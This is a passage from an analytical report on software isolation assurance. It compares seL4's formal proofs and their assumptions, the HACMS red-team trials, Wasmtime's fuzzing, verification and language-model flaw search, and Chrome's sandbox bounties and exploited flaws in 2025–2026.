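- The kernel must manage the processor's caches correctly, including the cache that stores address translations. The proofs treat these operations as having no effect on the kernel's own behaviour.
- Devices with direct memory access, such as most network cards, can write to memory without passing the processor's checks. The proofs assume that a system has no such devices or that they do not misbehave.
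- For confidentiality only, the model of the hardware must include every channel through which information can flow. The developers know that it does not, because it leaves out timing.

The assumption about devices affects nearly every useful system. Component B, for example, needs a network card to reach the accounting server. An IOMMU, hardware that confines a device to part of the memory, can enforce the assumption. But according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, so an auditor has to check its settings by other means.

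The proofs cover how the kernel manages virtual memory, which it uses to separate programs. But they also rely on a set of conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally, and Isabelle cannot check whether the developers thought of every condition. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that this leaves room for human error. It considers an error in the proof checker much less likely than a false assumption.

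The Foundation reasonably presents the list as an advantage, since a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of reading thousands of lines. The list is also public, so attackers who read it know where to start too.

### Many kernels with one name

Not every build of seL4 is verified. Developers can build the kernel for several processors, with various features on or off, and each proof applies only to particular settings. The table shows which proofs existed in late 2026. "Yes" means that a proof exists for at least one board of that type.

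| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, without virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, with MCS | Yes, since 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86, without virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
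| 64-bit x86, with virtual machines | No | No | No |
| Ordinary multicore, on any processor | No | No | No |

The multicore entry matters most because nearly all modern computers have several cores. In ordinary multicore use, one kernel serves all the cores, and the seL4 Foundation does not expect this version to satisfy the confidentiality theorem even in principle. seL4's developers are working on an alternative that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, with its own share of memory. Each copy stays close to the single-core kernel they have already verified.

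### The release of July 2026

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. It also reports small defects in every class of unverified code inside verified configurations, such as the boot code and the hardware assumptions. The Foundation has an interest in reporting a good record, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

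Fisher and colleagues describe a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in C compilers by fuzzing. Those in CompCert were in a front end that the proof did not yet cover and in the model of the hardware. After six processor-years of testing, his team had found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, but had found some in the same stages of every other compiler it tested.

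seL4's developers concentrated on checking the proof's assumptions for version 16.0.0, released on July 22, 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three security flaws, two of which affected verified configurations.

One of the two flaws could crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm, and the developers rated it critical. The kernel did cache maintenance on a piece of memory without first checking whether the capability for that memory was out of date. Every earlier version had the flaw. In March, Heiser had said that the verification rules out crashes, subject to the proof's assumptions. One of those assumptions, that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel's behaviour, was false in this case. An attacker needed considerable authority over memory to cause the crash, and the two standard frameworks for building seL4 systems do not give components that authority.

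The other flaw that reached verified configurations involved a processor register on Arm. When the kernel switched between guest operating systems in virtual machines, one guest could overwrite a value that belonged to another. The developers rated this limited breach of integrity as medium severity. The security proofs are about integrity, but they assume that the kernel switches registers correctly, so they did not rule out this flaw.

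The most dangerous flaw was in an unverified configuration, 64-bit x86 with virtual machines. A malicious virtual machine monitor, working with a malicious guest, could run its own code inside the kernel and take over the machine. The developers rated the flaw critical, and it had been present since version 13.0.0. It meant that a system's owner had to trust the monitor to keep virtual machines apart, which seL4's developers often say is unnecessary because the monitor runs outside the kernel. The flaw contradicts no theorem, since the proofs don't cover this configuration, but it exposed anyone who had chosen seL4 for its proofs and then enabled the configuration.

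Further proof work found some of the bugs that this release fixed. The developers had just finished the functional correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V and were working on the same proof for 64-bit Arm. They say this work found "a number of the issues" but do not name them. The most likely candidates are several minor bugs whose fixes are labelled MCS, such as missing information in error messages and a missing check on a queue. The three security flaws are unlikely candidates because the worst was in x86 code, which the MCS proofs did not cover, and the other two were in operations that the proofs assume to be correct.

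The crash also shows how narrow the record of zero defects is. Most programmers would call a missing check a kernel bug, but the seL4 Foundation attributes the flaw to a verification assumption, since the code matched a specification in which cache maintenance was harmless. Both descriptions are accurate, though the first matters more to users whose machines crash.

For version 17.0.0, the developers continued the search by auditing code that the proofs do not cover in verified configurations. They also repaired unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

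### Trials by a red team

A proof about a kernel does not show whether a complete machine built on it will withstand attack. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. From 2012 to 2017, researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

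Fisher and colleagues, who managed the program, describe a threat model in which the attackers could not touch the vehicles but had complete knowledge of them, including the design process and all the source code. The program assumed the hardware was correct. A Red Team of professional penetration testers, led by Draper Laboratory, played the attackers. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the team took part in design meetings.

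In 2013 the Red Team broke into the original helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party components, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018). The team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs a separate flight computer. They first ran the old software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. Next they divided the software into parts that could exchange only the messages they needed. They rewrote critical parts in a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software in a virtual machine running ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

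At the end of the second phase, the Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt vehicles from outside and failed. The organisers also gave the team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, to simulate a successful attack on the camera software. The team could then destroy the camera application, but it could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attack from the partition was repeated in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed again. Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks on the helicopter in flight, one from an infected USB device and one from malicious camera software. These were prepared demonstrations, so the six weeks of open-ended searching are better evidence.

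Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the Red Team's final report, says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the program. Some were in communications, much of which DARPA had ruled out of scope. Others arose because non-experts misused the tools and believed they had stronger guarantees than they did. DARPA, by contrast, states that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked", and Cofer and colleagues, who helped to build the vehicles, say that the Red Team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

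The remaining weaknesses were in the specifications. The Red Team made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor. It also got an aircraft past its geofence, a program meant to keep it inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues say the researchers had proved the helicopter's geofence functionally correct. Draper Laboratory does not say which aircraft crossed its geofence, but blames a specification that did not match what people intuitively wanted. A proof of functional correctness cannot detect such a mistake, because it shows only that the program matches its specification.

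seL4 itself came out well. In a passage that Cofer and colleagues quote, the Red Team reported no failure of isolation in any of the formally verified components it assessed in the final phase. The trials also exercised much that seL4's theorems leave out, including the real processors, the set-up of the partitions and the mostly unverified tool that assembled the software. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof, and relied on the mission computer to shield it from the outside world. An easy way through any of these would probably have come to light in six weeks of work with the source code.

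The trials are weaker evidence of how much seL4 contributed to the improvement, because the rebuilt vehicles also checked that commands came from an authorised sender, and much of their new code was free of memory errors. The quadcopter had also withstood a six-week attack at the end of the first phase, before its design included seL4.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a kernel has no flaws, as the 1984 test of Multics showed. The later quadcopter ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor. According to the seL4 Foundation, every earlier version of seL4 for that setup had the register flaw that the developers fixed in July 2026. The Red Team therefore probably had the faulty source code. The flaw would have been of little use to them, because it lets one guest operating system interfere with another and the quadcopter had only one guest. The flaw remained in the kernel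 for nine years after the program ended.

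## Wasmtime: fuzzing, proof and a search by language models

seL4 keeps programs apart with a small kernel and the processor's memory hardware. Wasmtime relies mainly on a compiler. It runs programs in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that started in web browsers, and lets one ordinary process run code from many strangers. The cloud company Fastly uses it for its customers' code. The Bytecode Alliance, the non-profit organisation behind Wasmtime, publishes all the source.

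By early 2026 Wasmtime's developers had been fuzzing it for years, and researchers had verified part of its compiler. The developers then searched the code with language models and found 11 more flaws in two weeks. They also worked out why the older checks had missed several of them, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the methods.

### Confinement by compiler

A WebAssembly program, called a module, cannot make system calls. It can only calculate, use its own memory and call the functions that its host, the program that embeds Wasmtime, has given it. If the office compiled its bookkeeping program to WebAssembly, it could give the module one function for reading invoices and another for sending totals, and the module would have no other access to anything outside its own memory.

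For file access, hosts usually offer WASI, a standard set of functions. Rust Digger's *path resolution*, a copy of WASI's documentation, explains that every file path starts from a directory handle that the host supplies and that works as a capability. WASI even forbids paths that leave the directory and come back, because a program could use them to learn which directories exist outside.

Each running module also has its own linear memory, an unbroken range of bytes numbered from zero. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* describes how the company confined modules to this memory without checking each access. A standard WebAssembly address *a* has 32 bits, so it is always below 2<sup>32</sup>, or 4 GiB. The compiler translates an access to *a* into an access to the real address

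base + *a*, where 0 ≤ *a* < 2<sup>32</sup>

and "base" is the start of the module's region. The host makes each region larger than 4 GiB and puts guard pages between regions, which stop any module that touches them. No value of *a* can then reach another module's memory. Newer modules can use 64-bit addresses, which could point almost anywhere, so for them the compiler has to add an explicit comparison with the size of the memory.

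This works only if the compiler translates faithfully. In 2021 Fastly discovered that Cranelift, now Wasmtime's default compiler, sometimes treated *a* as a signed number. Under that reading, any *a* of 2<sup>31</sup> or more stands for *a* − 2<sup>32</sup>, and the access goes to

base + *a* − 2<sup>32</sup>

which is up to 2 GiB before the start of the module's memory. According to Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module*, a specially crafted module could have reached memory in another sandbox or interfered with the server process itself. Fastly's engineers found the flaw because a module from a researcher at KTH, a Swedish university, behaved strangely in production. They then audited the modules on their servers and found none that someone had built to exploit it.

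The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the attacker writes its input. Most compilers only have to handle code from programmers who want it to work.

### The checks before 2026

Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) lists the project's existing precautions. The first is that the developers write Wasmtime in Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Some operations need sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over responsibility for memory. The developers restrict these sections and test all of them with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code slowly and reports forbidden operations. Rust protects the Cranelift compiler while it runs, but does not check the machine code Cranelift produces, which can still contain mistakes such as a wrong addition.

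The developers also review code from the many outside packages Wasmtime depends on. A tool called cargo vet records which versions a trusted person has audited.

Wasmtime's maintainers require continuous fuzzing for all applicable "tier 1" features, which have the highest level of support. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for open-source projects, runs most of this fuzzing. Wasmtime also includes defences against Spectre, a family of side-channel attacks on processors.

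The last precaution is proof. Cranelift translates a program with lowering rules, each of which replaces a pattern in the compiler's internal code with machine instructions. To verify a rule, researchers describe in logic what the pattern and the instructions compute, then prove that the results agree for every input.

Such a proof can catch a rule that handles overflow incorrectly. As a toy example, suppose that numbers have eight bits, so sums wrap round to zero at 256. The internal code specifies *a* + *b* with wrapping, but the rule translates it into an instruction that adds without wrapping. The results match when the sum is below 256, but for *a* = 200 and *b* = 100, the wrapped sum is 44 and the unwrapped sum is 300. If the module has 100 bytes of memory and the compiler uses the wrapped sum for the bounds check and the unwrapped sum for the access, address 44 passes the check but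 the program reads address 300.

The Bytecode Alliance says in a list that Cranelift's "code generator has been formally verified", but in its longer explanation it mentions only the lowering rules, which are one part of the compiler. The 2021 flaw arose because one part of the compiler relied on the upper half of a register being zero, while another sometimes filled that half with ones when it reloaded a value. Proving each rule separately can miss an error of this kind.

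### What a fuzzer notices

A coverage-guided fuzzer runs a program on some starting inputs and records which branches of the code each one reaches. It keeps any input that reaches new code, makes altered copies of it and repeats the process. This gradually gets the fuzzer past the early checks that would reject almost any random input.

The fuzzer also needs an oracle, a test of whether the program's behaviour was wrong. The simplest oracle reports a crash. Routine fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz found a 2024 flaw in Wasmtime that always ended in a crash, according to GitLab's database of security advisories. Many compiler errors produce a wrong answer without causing a crash. Differential fuzzing can catch these by running the same program on two implementations and reporting any difference in the results. It suits WebAssembly because the standard fixes nearly every result and several independent engines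 exist. Wasmtime's developers use some of these engines for comparison. Differential fuzzing misses a mistake that both implementations make.

Suppose a module with 100 bytes of memory passes a piece of text to the host. The text is in UTF-16, an encoding built from units of two bytes. If it starts at byte *s* and has *n* units, the host should accept it only if

*s* + 2*n* ≤ 100

The programmer forgets that each unit takes two bytes and writes *s* + *n* ≤ 100.

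A fuzzer that generates only valid text might try *s* = 20 and *n* = 30. The text ends at byte 80, both versions of the check accept it, and the host receives the right words. Testing millions more valid texts would not reveal the fault, because the faulty check accepts everything the correct one accepts. The fuzzer's coverage report would still show that it had run every line of the check.

If *s* = 60 and *n* = 30, the text would end at byte 120, so the host should refuse it. The faulty check calculates 90 and lets the host read 20 bytes that don't belong to the module. A crash oracle detects the error only if those bytes are in a guard page. A differential oracle detects it if the other engine refuses the text. An oracle that checks whether the host refuses every invalid text detects it at once, but someone has to write that oracle and generate invalid texts for it.

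GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* describes this error in Wasmtime, where a check counted units instead of bytes. It was one of the flaws the language models found.

### Three weeks with language models

Developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California, San Diego carried out the search in the three weeks before April 9. Shun Kashiwa, from the university, built a harness, software that directs several agents and collects their results. The agents read the code with a particular processor and compiler in mind and suggested possible flaws. The harness then tried to reproduce each flaw with a working attack or a test input.

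The developers directed the agents mainly to the code that compiles WebAssembly to machine instructions and to the parts of the runtime that use unsafe Rust. Chris Fallin of F5 wrote prompts for both of Wasmtime's compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch, and Alex Crichton of Akamai led the repairs. Bobby Holley of Mozilla helped the team reuse techniques from a similar search of Firefox.

Reproduction is essential because a language model can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist. The procedure resembles the flaw hypothesis method, with agents doing much of the work of listing and confirming suspected flaws. Like a fuzzing oracle, it can miss real flaws, because one that the agents cannot demonstrate looks like a false alarm. This nearly happened with one of the critical flaws. Winch made the same wrong assumption on 64-bit Arm processors and on x86-64, the usual processors in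 PCs and servers, but GitLab mentions a working demonstration only for Arm.

The search led to 11 of the 12 advisories that the Bytecode Alliance published on April 9. The twelfth was for a minor flaw a user had found in ordinary work. The project had never published so many advisories at once. Two of them were critical, as many as in the project's entire earlier history.

| Part of Wasmtime | Advisories from the search | Severity | Main effects |
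|---|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | 1 critical, 2 moderate, 1 low | Access outside the sandbox, with a working attack on 64-bit Arm; host crashes; leaked host data |
| Cranelift | 2 | 1 critical, 1 moderate | Access outside the sandbox on 64-bit Arm; possible crash on x86-64 |
| Text conversion between components | 3 | 3 moderate | Host reads or writes in the wrong place, or crashes |
| Rest of the runtime | 2 | 1 moderate, 1 low | Host crash; data left over from one module visible to the next |

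Neither of the flaws rated critical gave an attacker a way out of a default installation. Winch is not the default compiler, so its flaw affected only hosts that had chosen it. In the Cranelift flaw, a mismatch like the one in the toy rule, the compiler checked one address and used another. According to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, a copy of the project's advisory, this affected only modules with 64-bit addresses on Arm, and only if the host had switched off the Spectre defences, which are on by default. Those defences had blocked an attack that had nothing to do with Spectre, which is a good argument for keeping more than one layer of defence.

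Because of the moderate-severity Cranelift flaw, the compiler could load eight bytes more than it needed for one instruction. Earlier in 2026, the developers had published an advisory for the same mistake in another instruction. Either people had not looked for similar flaws then, or they had missed this one.

The models found flaws that fuzzing had missed. The announcement doesn't include how many suspected flaws failed validation or what the search cost, so readers can't tell from it whether the models were more efficient than fuzzing.

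### Three gaps in the older checks

The Bytecode Alliance's developers had written individual tests of text conversion with valid and invalid text, but their fuzzer generated only valid text. They think fuzzing with invalid text could have found all three conversion flaws. They plan to fuzz more invalid programs but expect difficulty because, in their experience, checking that invalid programs stop correctly is much harder than checking that valid ones run correctly.

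The second gap was that neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on 64-bit Arm, because OSS-Fuzz has no Arm machines. Developers had run the fuzzers on Arm only occasionally, while working on Arm code. They don't know whether continuous fuzzing would have found the Arm flaws. Both compilers have tier 1 status, so an outsider who read the rule about continuous fuzzing could easily have assumed that it covered Arm. An auditor should ask which machines the fuzzers run on.

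The third gap was in the proof, because nobody had updated its formal model to include the changes in Wasmtime 32.0.0. That version introduced the critical Cranelift flaw in a lowering rule, the kind of code that researchers had verified. A new version comes out about once a month, so the flaw was in released software for about a year. When the developers updated the model, the verification flagged the flaw.

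The old proof was still valid, but it covered rules that Cranelift no longer used. seL4's July flaws came from code or assumptions that its proofs did not check, while here the right check existed but nobody had run it on the new code. The developers knew about the flaw when they updated the model, so this was not a blind test. But the check is mechanical, so knowing about the flaw would not change its result as long as they described the new rules correctly. If they had run it before releasing version 32.0.0, it would very probably have caught the flaw.

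The remedy is to run the verification automatically on every change to the lowering rules. The developers were already working on this and decided to speed it up. They also plan to find a provider for continuous fuzzing on Arm, and to require a search with language models for every future tier 1 feature. They want to put the Wasmtime-specific parts of the harness in the public repository, where attackers could use them too. That seems reasonable, since a capable attacker can build a harness anyway.

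### Flaws that outlasted the search

The search slowed after the first week and found nothing new after the second. Wasmtime's later advisories show that many flaws were still there.

The first came on April 30, a moderate flaw that let a module crash the host by requesting an enormous table. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) lists fixes for two release lines that the developers had already patched on April 9, so the flaw was almost certainly present during the search.

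Several more were in the code that enforces WASI's file permissions:

- In May the developers fixed a flaw that let a module empty a file it had permission only to read. OSV's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026), from an open database of vulnerabilities, lists two of April's patched releases among the affected versions. One missing assignment had caused it.
- A module could also overwrite a read-only file by linking or moving it into a directory where it had permission to write. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026), a record that Spain's cybersecurity institute published in July, gives version ranges that again include April's releases.
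- A third flaw let a module escape its directory through paths with trailing slashes. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* (2026) rates it 8.8 out of 10 and lists fixes for the long-running 24 and 36 lines, so it was probably an old flaw too.

These flaws are poor evidence against the search, because file permissions were not its main target. They still matter to a host like the office, whose file rule depends on this code, because a module could get the host to overwrite a protected file without escaping from its memory.

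The compiler flaws are better evidence, because Cranelift was a main target. On October 19 the maintainers published advisories for two more sandbox escapes in Cranelift and rated each 9.9 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that one affected only 64-bit Arm and the other affected every processor. The maintainers had reported no attacks.

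The Arm flaw made the program jump to a wrong address when a module contained an extremely large jump table. Every release line had the flaw until October, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), an entry in a security company's vulnerability feed. Arm users who had installed April's fixes were therefore still exposed to a critical escape through the same compiler.

The other flaw affected very large functions, where a number could become too big for the space that Cranelift had reserved for it, and the compiler then confused one value with another. Verified lowering rules would not help much, since even a correct rule gives a wrong result when the compiler applies it to the wrong value. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026) shows that version 43.0.0 no longer had the flaw. That version was already out when the April search ended, so agents reading the newest code could not have found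 the flaw. But the older version 36 line kept it until October, even though users of that line had received a security update in April.

The project backports fixes for security flaws to its supported older versions, but not fixes for other bugs. Someone may have removed this flaw from the newest code without recognising its importance, or an unrelated change may have removed it. Either way, the 36 line stayed vulnerable for at least six months after the newest version was safe. If the developers have misjudged any of the minor bugs that the April search found, those bugs could also remain in older versions after they are fixed in the newest one.

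A third Cranelift flaw became public on December 4. A jump's distance could overflow at the ends of its range. OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) rates the severity at 9.8 and lists all earlier versions in the supported lines as affected. Such lists sometimes include old versions that nobody has tested, but if this one is right, the flaw was also there in April.

All three of these compiler flaws involve numbers that become incorrect at extreme sizes. Fuzzers tend to favour small inputs, which run faster, and this may help explain why fuzzing had not found the flaws.

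Some flaws reported later were introduced after the April search, so it could not have found them. RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* describes one that affects only version 46.0.0 and later, released long after that search.

### What a dry week means

Suppose that some flaws remain and that a search finds flaw *i* at an average rate of *r<sub>i</sub>* per week. The expected number of new finds per week is then

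*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r<sub>m</sub>*

where *m* is the number of flaws left. If the finds are independent, the chance of a week with none is e<sup>−*R*</sup>. By the rule of three, one dry week rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three finds a week. The first two weeks had averaged 5.5, so the search had probably slowed, but the third week alone can't show that it was exhausted. The developers were also busy with repairs and may have searched less by then.

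Even a very low *R* is weak evidence about *m*. A thousand flaws with a rate of 0.001 each give *R* = 1, and such a search finds nothing in 37% of weeks. It would also find nothing if all the remaining flaws were in code that the agents never read.

If a search has stopped finding flaws, another team with similar models, prompts and targets would probably find little more at the same cost. This is useful because attackers can rent many of the same models. The developers also had a better reason to stop than the Michigan students, who were finding flaws faster and faster when their semester ended.

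But the rates apply only to a particular search. A stronger model or a better prompt may raise many of them. For example, once the October flaws were public, anyone could tell an agent to look for other numbers that overflow at extreme sizes. Owners should therefore repeat a search when the code changes, when models improve or when someone finds a new class of flaw.

### Notice of a security release

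Wasmtime's developers announce security releases in advance on a public mailing list. On April 6, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) gave the date, the approximate hour and the highest severity among the flaws, which was critical, but left out what the flaws were and which parts of Wasmtime had them. Operators could arrange for someone to be ready to install the update without attackers learning what to exploit.

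The amount of notice varies, but not according to severity. The developers gave six days for a moderate flaw in February, three days for the critical ones in April, and one day for the high-severity file flaw in May, so operators cannot count on having several days to prepare. Crichton and Hickey (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, also announced a delay to version 45.0.0 so that it would include the May fix.

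Attackers also learn from an advance notice when to start comparing the new source code with the old. They could do that after any release, so the notice probably helps operators more than attackers. But it helps only operators on a supported version. Support for the 24 line ended on August 20, 2026, and its users got no fix for the October flaws.

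## Chrome: paying for sandbox escapes and estimating the flaws left

Like Wasmtime's developers, Google searches its own code for flaws. It also pays outsiders who report flaws in Chrome, and it has paid the most for sandbox escapes. The payments give a rough idea of what an attack costs, which can be compared with Google's records of real attacks.

### A renderer that may be hostile

Chrome runs a web page's code, which comes from an untrusted source, in a process called a renderer. Chromium's published design document, *Sandbox*, tells developers to treat sandboxed code as malicious almost from the moment the process starts. A renderer can lay out the page and run its scripts, but it can't open the user's files directly. For operations like this, it has to send a request to the broker, a more privileged process that checks the request against a policy and then carries it out or refuses.

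In Chrome, the broker is the browser process, which also manages windows and tabs, so it is far bigger than Anderson said a reference monitor should be.

Windows itself enforces most of the restrictions on Chrome's renderers there. The broker starts each renderer with a restricted token, an identity with so few rights that the renderer can open almost no existing files. Other Windows features stop the renderer from starting programs, reading the clipboard or sending messages to other programs' windows. Code in the renderer also redirects some Windows calls to the broker, but Chromium's developers don't rely on this for security because hostile code can skip the redirection and call Windows directly. The token's restrictions still apply to those direct calls.

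Windows is therefore part of the trusted computing base. According to the design document, there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling a Windows system service, so a bug in such a service can defeat the sandbox. Chrome reduces the risk by blocking renderers from using one large part of the Windows kernel. Antivirus products can increase the risk by loading their own code into the renderer.

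Chrome also keeps different websites in separate renderers, a design called Site Isolation. Without it, an attacker who took over the renderer of a malicious page might find the user's bank account details in the same memory.

To take over a computer from a web page, an attacker usually has to chain at least two flaws. One, often in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, lets the page run its own machine code inside the renderer. Another lets the attacker escape the sandbox through the browser process, some other privileged process or the operating system. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, describes a longer chain on Android phones that combined flaws in the renderer, a graphics library and the graphics chip's kernel driver.

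### What Google pays for

Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program FAQ* defines a sandbox escape as a bug that lets malicious code run in a process without a sandbox or get around the sandbox's protections. Breaking Site Isolation belongs to a different category because it lets the attacker act as another website without reaching the rest of the computer.

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in the version that applied in 2025, set the reward for a sandbox escape on the assumption that the attacker already controlled a renderer, and added a second reward if the researcher also showed how to take one over. Researchers could therefore test the sandbox without first finding a way to compromise a renderer, much as the Red Team in the helicopter trials started with full control of the Linux partition.

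According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, a working exploit must succeed against a released version of Chrome on an up-to-date operating system and open a command shell with the user's rights. Only the first usable report of a flaw earns money, and even that report earns nothing if one of Google's own fuzzers finds the flaw within 48 hours.

Reports written with AI disrupted this system in 2026. By March the programme had received more reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). On April 30 Google changed the rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports a new base reward of $500 for a memory error and says some rewards had shrunk to a tenth of their former size. Google now wanted short reports with concrete proof of a bug, since AI had made long write-ups effortless. It also dropped its bonuses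 for taking over a renderer because AI had made such finds "almost routine", a phrase quoted in Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026).

Google partly reversed the cuts on October 13. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) reports a new base of $2,000, along with up to $20,000 for a serious sandbox escape that doesn't involve a memory error. Such an escape might exploit a mistake in the broker's rules. For memory errors, the most comparable maximum payments are:

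| What the researcher demonstrates | 2025 | Since October 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled write to the browser process's memory | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Write to a renderer's memory | $50,000 | $8,000 |
| Working exploit that leaves the sandbox | $250,000 | $250,000 bonus, but none left by October 16 |

The April rules limited the largest bonus to four payments. OKDiario's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* (2026), a Spanish news report, says the bonus was $250,000 for a chain that worked from a web page and $200,000 for one that needed a testing feature. That feature, MojoJS, lets researchers simulate a renderer under an attacker's control. By October 16 Google had paid all four bonuses and had not said when it would offer more.

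### What a price can show

A reward that someone has collected is good evidence that an attack was possible at about that price. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that one researcher earned the top payment in 2025 for an escape through Mojo, the system that carries messages between Chrome's processes. The four bonuses of 2026 suggest that several people could still build an escape for about that much.

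The price is only a rough guide because a researcher can't be sure of being paid. Let *W* be the reward and *p* the chance of finding a flaw and reporting it first. Someone who works only for the money will search if the cost *c* satisfies

*c* < *pW*

With *W* = $250,000 and *p* = 1/5, the search is worth starting only if it costs less than $50,000. Duplicate reports reduce *p*, so more competitors can make the same reward less attractive. Some researchers also work for a salary, a degree or their reputation, and may spend more than the reward is worth.

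An unclaimed reward is much weaker evidence. Perhaps nobody looked at the right code, or the people able to find a flaw expected someone else to report it first. Someone may also have found a flaw and sold it. In its reward FAQ, Google admits that exploit brokers may pay more than it does and asks researchers to consider the people whom buyers might target.

In early 2026, Google engineers built a harness around Gemini, the company's language model, and used it to search Chrome's code. They found a confused-deputy flaw that let a compromised renderer make the browser process read local files. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years, while anyone could read the source and Google was paying for sandbox escapes.

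Prices also don't measure how useful a flaw is to an attacker. Jihyeon Jeong of Seoul National University reported a V8 flaw on August 6 and received $2,500. When Google released the fix a month later, it knew that an exploit was already in circulation, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). Google had rated the flaw only medium. By itself it let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox, but an attacker who already had a sandbox escape could combine the two to run code outside it.

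### Escapes in real attacks

Real attacks also test the sandbox, and they don't depend on what Google chooses to reward. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 flaws, across all kinds of software, that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was public. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger browser defences are working, but warn that attackers have also become better at hiding.

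The review describes five browser sandbox escapes from 2025. One went through Windows, one through the Android system software, and three through graphics software for particular chips or Apple devices. Charrier and colleagues stress that none was generic to the browser sandbox, since each exploited a component of the operating system or hardware.

That is encouraging, but Chrome's own code was still partly at fault in some of the escapes. The Windows escape depended on a missing check on special values that passed through Chrome's message system. In two of the graphics escapes, part of the fault was in ANGLE, the component that translates graphics commands for Chrome. ANGLE failed to reject an invalid sequence in one case and passed on a wrong buffer size in the other. It is therefore safer to describe the five escapes as specific to one platform than as caused by the platform.

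The record for 2026 is less complete. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that on November 9 Google fixed the year's eighth Chrome flaw known to have an exploit. The official descriptions of at least three of the eight mention only code running inside the sandbox. These three are Jeong's flaw, a February flaw in the code for page styles (The Hacker News, *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack*, 2026), and a June flaw (Poireault, *Google Releases Patch for Chrome Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

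An April flaw in Dawn, a graphics component, is the best candidate for a sandbox escape. Red Hat's *Bug 2453700 (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026) describes an attacker who has already compromised the renderer and then uses the flaw to run code, which fits the second step of an exploit chain. But Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026) found no public details of the exploit, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had used it to escape the sandbox.

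Attackers probably used more escapes in both years than are known. Some who exploit a renderer flaw may want only the data on one website, which doesn't require an escape, but many will also have had an escape that nobody caught. Charrier and colleagues say that in earlier years investigators of attacks on phones sometimes recovered only part of an exploit chain.

### Firefox and the second search

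Searches of Firefox show how much the number of flaws found can depend on the searcher. Anthropic and Mozilla reported in March 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model wrote working exploits for only two of the 22, and these worked only in a test version without the browser's sandbox. In April Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in a search with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

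The second search found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, so the first count of 22 was a very poor measure of how many flaws Firefox had. Mozilla's engineers had already fuzzed and reviewed this code for many years.

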